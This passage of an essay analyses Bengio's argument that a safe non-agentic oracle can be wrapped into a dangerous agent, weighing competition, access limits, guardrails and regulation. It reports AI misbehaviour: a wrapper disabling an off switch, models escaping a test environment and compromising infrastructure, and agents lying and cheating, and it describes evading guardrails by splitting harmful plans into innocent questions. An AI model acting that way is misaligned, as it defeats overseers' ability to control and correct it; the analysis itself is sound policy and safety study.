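best score of any agent ≥ best score of any tool

The inequality is correct, but it allows the two to be equal, as Gwern acknowledges. It also compares the best possible systems, while developers have only the ones their training produces. Gwern therefore adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time left to make up for what it loses by exploring. An agent that tries ten new watering schedules for a week each, then finds that the usual one was best, has wasted half of a 20-week season. Over twenty seasons, the same ten weeks would be 2.5% of the time.

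The score may also leave out what people care about. In the earlier greenhouse example, the wrapper got a better score by disabling the off switch, which made it more dangerous.

#### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered Gwern in an online comment. He expected tools and agents to specialise, though he did not deny that people would build agents and did not insist on keeping humans in the loop. He argued that training a model to predict a fixed body of data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, so large static predictors would account for most of the computation even inside agents. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as a predictor that took 99.9% of the computation plus a light "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot.

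If Barak is right, that weakens Gwern's second argument but strengthens Bengio's claim that conversion is easy. By Barak's proportions, someone who has a predictor that cost $100 million to train could adapt it into an agent for about $100,000. If Gwern is right that acting makes a system intelligent, a converted oracle would be a second-rate agent, and the most capable agents would not have started as oracles.

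Gwern's economic argument has held up so far. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building generalist agents. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals.

The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Today's agents still start out as text predictors, as Barak's account implies. But companies have since added reinforcement learning, so his 99.9% figure is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The success of that training doesn't fully prove Gwern right either, because a model can learn mathematics from scored attempts and still only answer questions.

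### One willing person or nearly everyone

Tallinn had treated conversion and competition as separate issues in his email of 25 May 2011, asking about the master program in one question and about rivalry in another. He suggested that if several groups had such oracles, they would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful, partly by reducing the time it spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a system would probably win.

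Gwern's economic argument is about what most groups with a non-agentic AI will do, while Bengio's argument about the wrapper requires only one group to turn it into a dangerous agent. Suppose 10,000 groups have a superhuman oracle, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this within the year. On average, 9,999 of them will not, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

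The two claims therefore need different evidence. ChaosGPT showed that somebody was willing to give an agent a terrible goal, but one joke project is no evidence about the market. Strong sales of coding agents show that customers want agents, but hardly any of those customers want to cause a catastrophe. A tax on agents might persuade most companies to stay with oracles and still not stop someone who wants to turn an oracle into a harmful agent, which is the risk in Bengio's argument. If wrappers worked badly with oracles, Bengio's argument would be weaker, but competing companies could still train agents directly.

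Competition could even make the conversion argument irrelevant by keeping companies from building an oracle at all. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies are so afraid of falling behind that they put all their attention into small changes to their current methods instead of trying his. He also still worried that, even if his method works, a single person who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the safety check on the AI's actions or tell it to "fend for yourself".

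## Why Bengio concludes that safe design needs regulation

In answer 8 of the FAQ, Bengio concludes that society must keep people from departing from a safe design. That conclusion supports laws only if people will not keep to such a design voluntarily and if rules would reduce the danger enough to outweigh their drawbacks.

In answer 5, Bengio supports the first premise by comparing AI to an arms race. Each company or army gains by trading safety for performance, but all end up worse off because they cannot coordinate. The competitive pressure Gwern describes therefore also matters to the wrapper argument, because it makes a voluntary agreement unlikely to last. The second premise depends on what the rules are. Karnofsky had asked for "security measures" in 2012 without naming any, but Bengio named several.

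### The rules Bengio proposed

The May 2023 post suggests banning powerful autonomous AI systems "unless proven safe". Bengio thought that countries could learn from their agreements on nuclear power and human cloning, but he wondered whether current international politics could manage the coordination. The FAQ adds more detail. Governments would

- license dangerous AI, test what it can do, audit it and require reports from its developers;
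- limit access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe;
- consider keeping the code and weights of large general-purpose systems secret if people could use them as weapons;
- ideally leave such systems to neutral international organisations, a cross between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN, backed by treaties "with real teeth".

The sceptic in the FAQ objects that nobody can write rules for a technology that does not exist yet. Bengio replies that international rules on biological agents do not depend on knowing the exact pathogen, and that licensing and audits suit any dangerous technology.

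A ban on agents would deter companies and careless hobbyists. It would do little to stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, because once they have a superhuman oracle, they need only the wrapper that turns it into an agent. Keeping the oracle away from them matters more, but Bengio's proposal may not do that. The access limits in answer 7 cover only systems that are not "demonstrably safe", and answer 8 calls an oracle safe. If that exempts the oracle, anyone can get it and write the wrapper.

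Regulators could close this gap by counting a system as safe only if it stays safe whatever program people put around it. By Bengio's argument, an unguarded superhuman oracle would fail that test, so the limits would cover the system he offered as a safe way to enjoy the benefits of AI. A doctor could perhaps still send questions to an oracle on a guarded server, but could not have her own copy.

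### How much restricting access would help

The FAQ's formula for the risk of catastrophe, if regulation stays as it is, was

risk = P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

Here A stands for affordable superhuman AI, B for a deliberately catastrophic goal, C for dangerous autonomy and D for defences that hold. P(B) and P(C) are conditional on A, and P(D) is conditional on A and on B or C. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19.

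Rules that keep engineering methods secret lower P(A), rules that limit access lower P(B) and P(C), and spending on defences raises P(D). Halving P(A) halves the risk, but halving both P(B) and P(C) reduces it by only 42%, because either event is enough for a catastrophe.

Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". To test this, suppose that n people have access and that each independently misuses the system with probability q. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The values of q in this table are illustrative:

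| Chance that a given user misuses it | 10,000 users | 10 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1% | 0.001% | 995-fold |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 0.1% | 632-fold |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 10% | 10-fold |

Bengio's remark holds in the first two rows. When misuse is rare, the chance of at least one misuse is close to n × q, so it falls roughly in proportion to the number of users. In the last row, about 100 of the 10,000 users would misuse the system, and the limit has to remove nearly all of them before the risk falls much. The remark also holds at the even odds used above. If the middle factor of 0.75 comes from many similar users, admitting a thousandth as many lowers it to about 0.0014, a 540-fold reduction.

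This assumes that the limit works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the weights leak and all 10,000 people get the system. The limit then reduces the risk in the middle row from 63% to about 3%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the leak. Security therefore matters more than a further cut in the number of authorised users. Bengio similarly argues in answer 11 that keeping an AI disconnected from the internet works only if nobody leaks or steals the code and weights and even bad actors follow the same procedures. He therefore wants strong public policies, including international ones.

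Limits on access might also lower P(D), since fewer people would have a superhuman AI to fight a rogue one. Bengio acknowledges this trade-off, but he thinks that having many AIs can help with defence only once they are safe. He worries most that one group will find an algorithm that puts its system far ahead of all others, since nobody else would then have a comparable AI to defend with.

### The guardrail

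The revised May post adds a technical option, in which the AI Scientist could make other AI systems safe by predicting whether their actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues developed the idea in 2025. They described how a non-agentic AI can be turned into an agent much as Bengio had in 2023, but added that a user might do this to Scientist AI by accident.

In their account, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are the means to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, no goals and almost no affordances. It also keeps no memory between questions. A wrapper like the greenhouse program adds goals, affordances and memory.

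Their remedy is a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Scientist AI makes the estimate, taking into account the plausible readings of the safety rules. In the greenhouse program, the line that runs the action would become:

```
if probability_of_harm(action) < threshold:
    result = run(action)
```

In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. They measure the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose disabling the off switch would raise that probability from 0.1% to 1%. The odds would become about ten times as high, so the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block this action but allow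 one that only doubled the odds, which would raise the log-odds by about 0.7.

The rule works only if doing nothing is safe. On a freezing night, a guardrail that blocks the heating could kill the tomatoes. Harm can also build up in small steps. Twenty actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass, but together they would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold for the whole deployment, but they have to assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay below it, because the check on single answers does not guarantee this.

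Their main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a predictor whose errors let harmful plans past the guardrail. They sort possible predictors into bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The safety case depends on these arguments, because the theorem is simple algebra given a limit on C. The design also needs a way to rewrite its training data to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The paper states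 requirements for this step but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero's research page includes the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on whether language models can detect interference with their internal activity, but no test of the guardrail. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He had called a similar design an open research problem in 2023, and his greater confidence so far rests on theory.

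*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper, challenges the theory by proving that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues already require a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it checks, but the paper also raises the question of why anyone would then still use the untrusted agent. One possible reason is that an agent trained to act may be better at long tasks than a predictor with the same knowledge. Another is that companies already sell such agents. Bengio and colleagues partly concede the point. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require changing the agent itself, and they suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails attached.

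A second result limits what a law could reasonably require. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a guard must err, so a guardrail may still work well in practice. A regulator could set a maximum error rate, but requiring perfection for every policy would be pointless.

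### Someone who leaves the guardrail out

If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and checks every answer before sending it, an outsider cannot delete the guardrail. He can still try to split a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers on his own computer, but that is harder than deleting one line of code, and the company might notice. The guardrail therefore offers some protection against hostile users, but only while the company controls the weights.

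The 2025 paper states that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse or conversion into an agent. Bengio therefore still concludes that a safe design is not enough, but his technical programme changes the kind of law he needs. Inspectors could check whether a few large developers protect their weights and run a guardrail, but they could hardly check whether anyone anywhere has written a wrapper.

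Bengio and colleagues also argue that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if safe AI can give them many of the benefits without dangerous agents. They do not expect treaties to remove the risk entirely. Although Bengio originally hoped to avoid the alignment problem by doing without agents, they say that humanity may need a safe superhuman agent to defend it against a rogue one.

### Objections to regulating agents

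The word *agent* is hard to define in a statute. Bengio and colleagues say that agency comes in degrees, and one setting could change AutoGPT from something close to a tool into an agent. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in Science, Michael Cohen, Bengio and three co-authors proposed a narrower rule, which would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and control the resources needed to build them. They argued that tests were unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of such agents. If so, forbidding agents "unless proven safe" amounts to a complete ban until somebody finds a way to prove safety without relying on testing, which LawZero is attempting. The definition would cover a superhuman oracle in a wrapper that plans far ahead, but probably not an oracle that only reports probabilities.

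The European Union's AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree, defining AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". Its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk include the model's autonomy and access to tools. A finding of systemic risk brings stricter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, and adds that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Such reports help regulators learn from an accident, but they come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

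Enforcing a ban could also restrict ordinary computing. A 100-line wrapper looks much like other programs that query a model, so finding every wrapper would mean inspecting private computers. Bengio says in answer 18 that societies must avoid a "Big Brother" outcome, and he compares the oversight he wants to existing controls on weapons and large money transfers. Yet he would also make people register in person for any internet account that lets them act online, which would affect nearly everyone. Monitoring the developers of large models is less intrusive, but it gets harder as costs fall. Once a midsize company can afford a superhuman AI, as in event A of the formula, inspectors would have far more places to watch.

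Open weights are a more serious problem for limits on access, because nobody can recall published copies. Bengio proposes keeping the weights of dangerous systems private, which requires every capable developer in every country to comply. He expects some to cheat, but thinks secret projects would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, and that other governments could detect and punish them. His comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because, as he notes in answer 4, bomb material is hard to get, while anyone can download software. Human cloning is not a close precedent either, since countries gave up little profit or military power by restricting it.

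Finally, agents are already in wide use. Bengio proposed his ban when AutoGPT could rarely finish a task, and a broad ban today would take away products that many people rely on. The word "powerful" leaves room for exceptions, and the FAQ accepts as safe existing systems that are neither superhuman nor general-purpose. But Bengio has become more worried about current agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he wrote that agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. That month he called for controls like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

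The July incident supports regulating agents, but it is weak evidence for the wrapper argument, because the company that built the models was running them as agents itself and no outsider had converted a safe oracle into an agent. For agents like these, a guardrail may be more practical than a ban, and LawZero wants its first product to check the actions of existing systems such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero's safety case does not yet cover agents built on Scientist AI itself, which its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a subject of current research.
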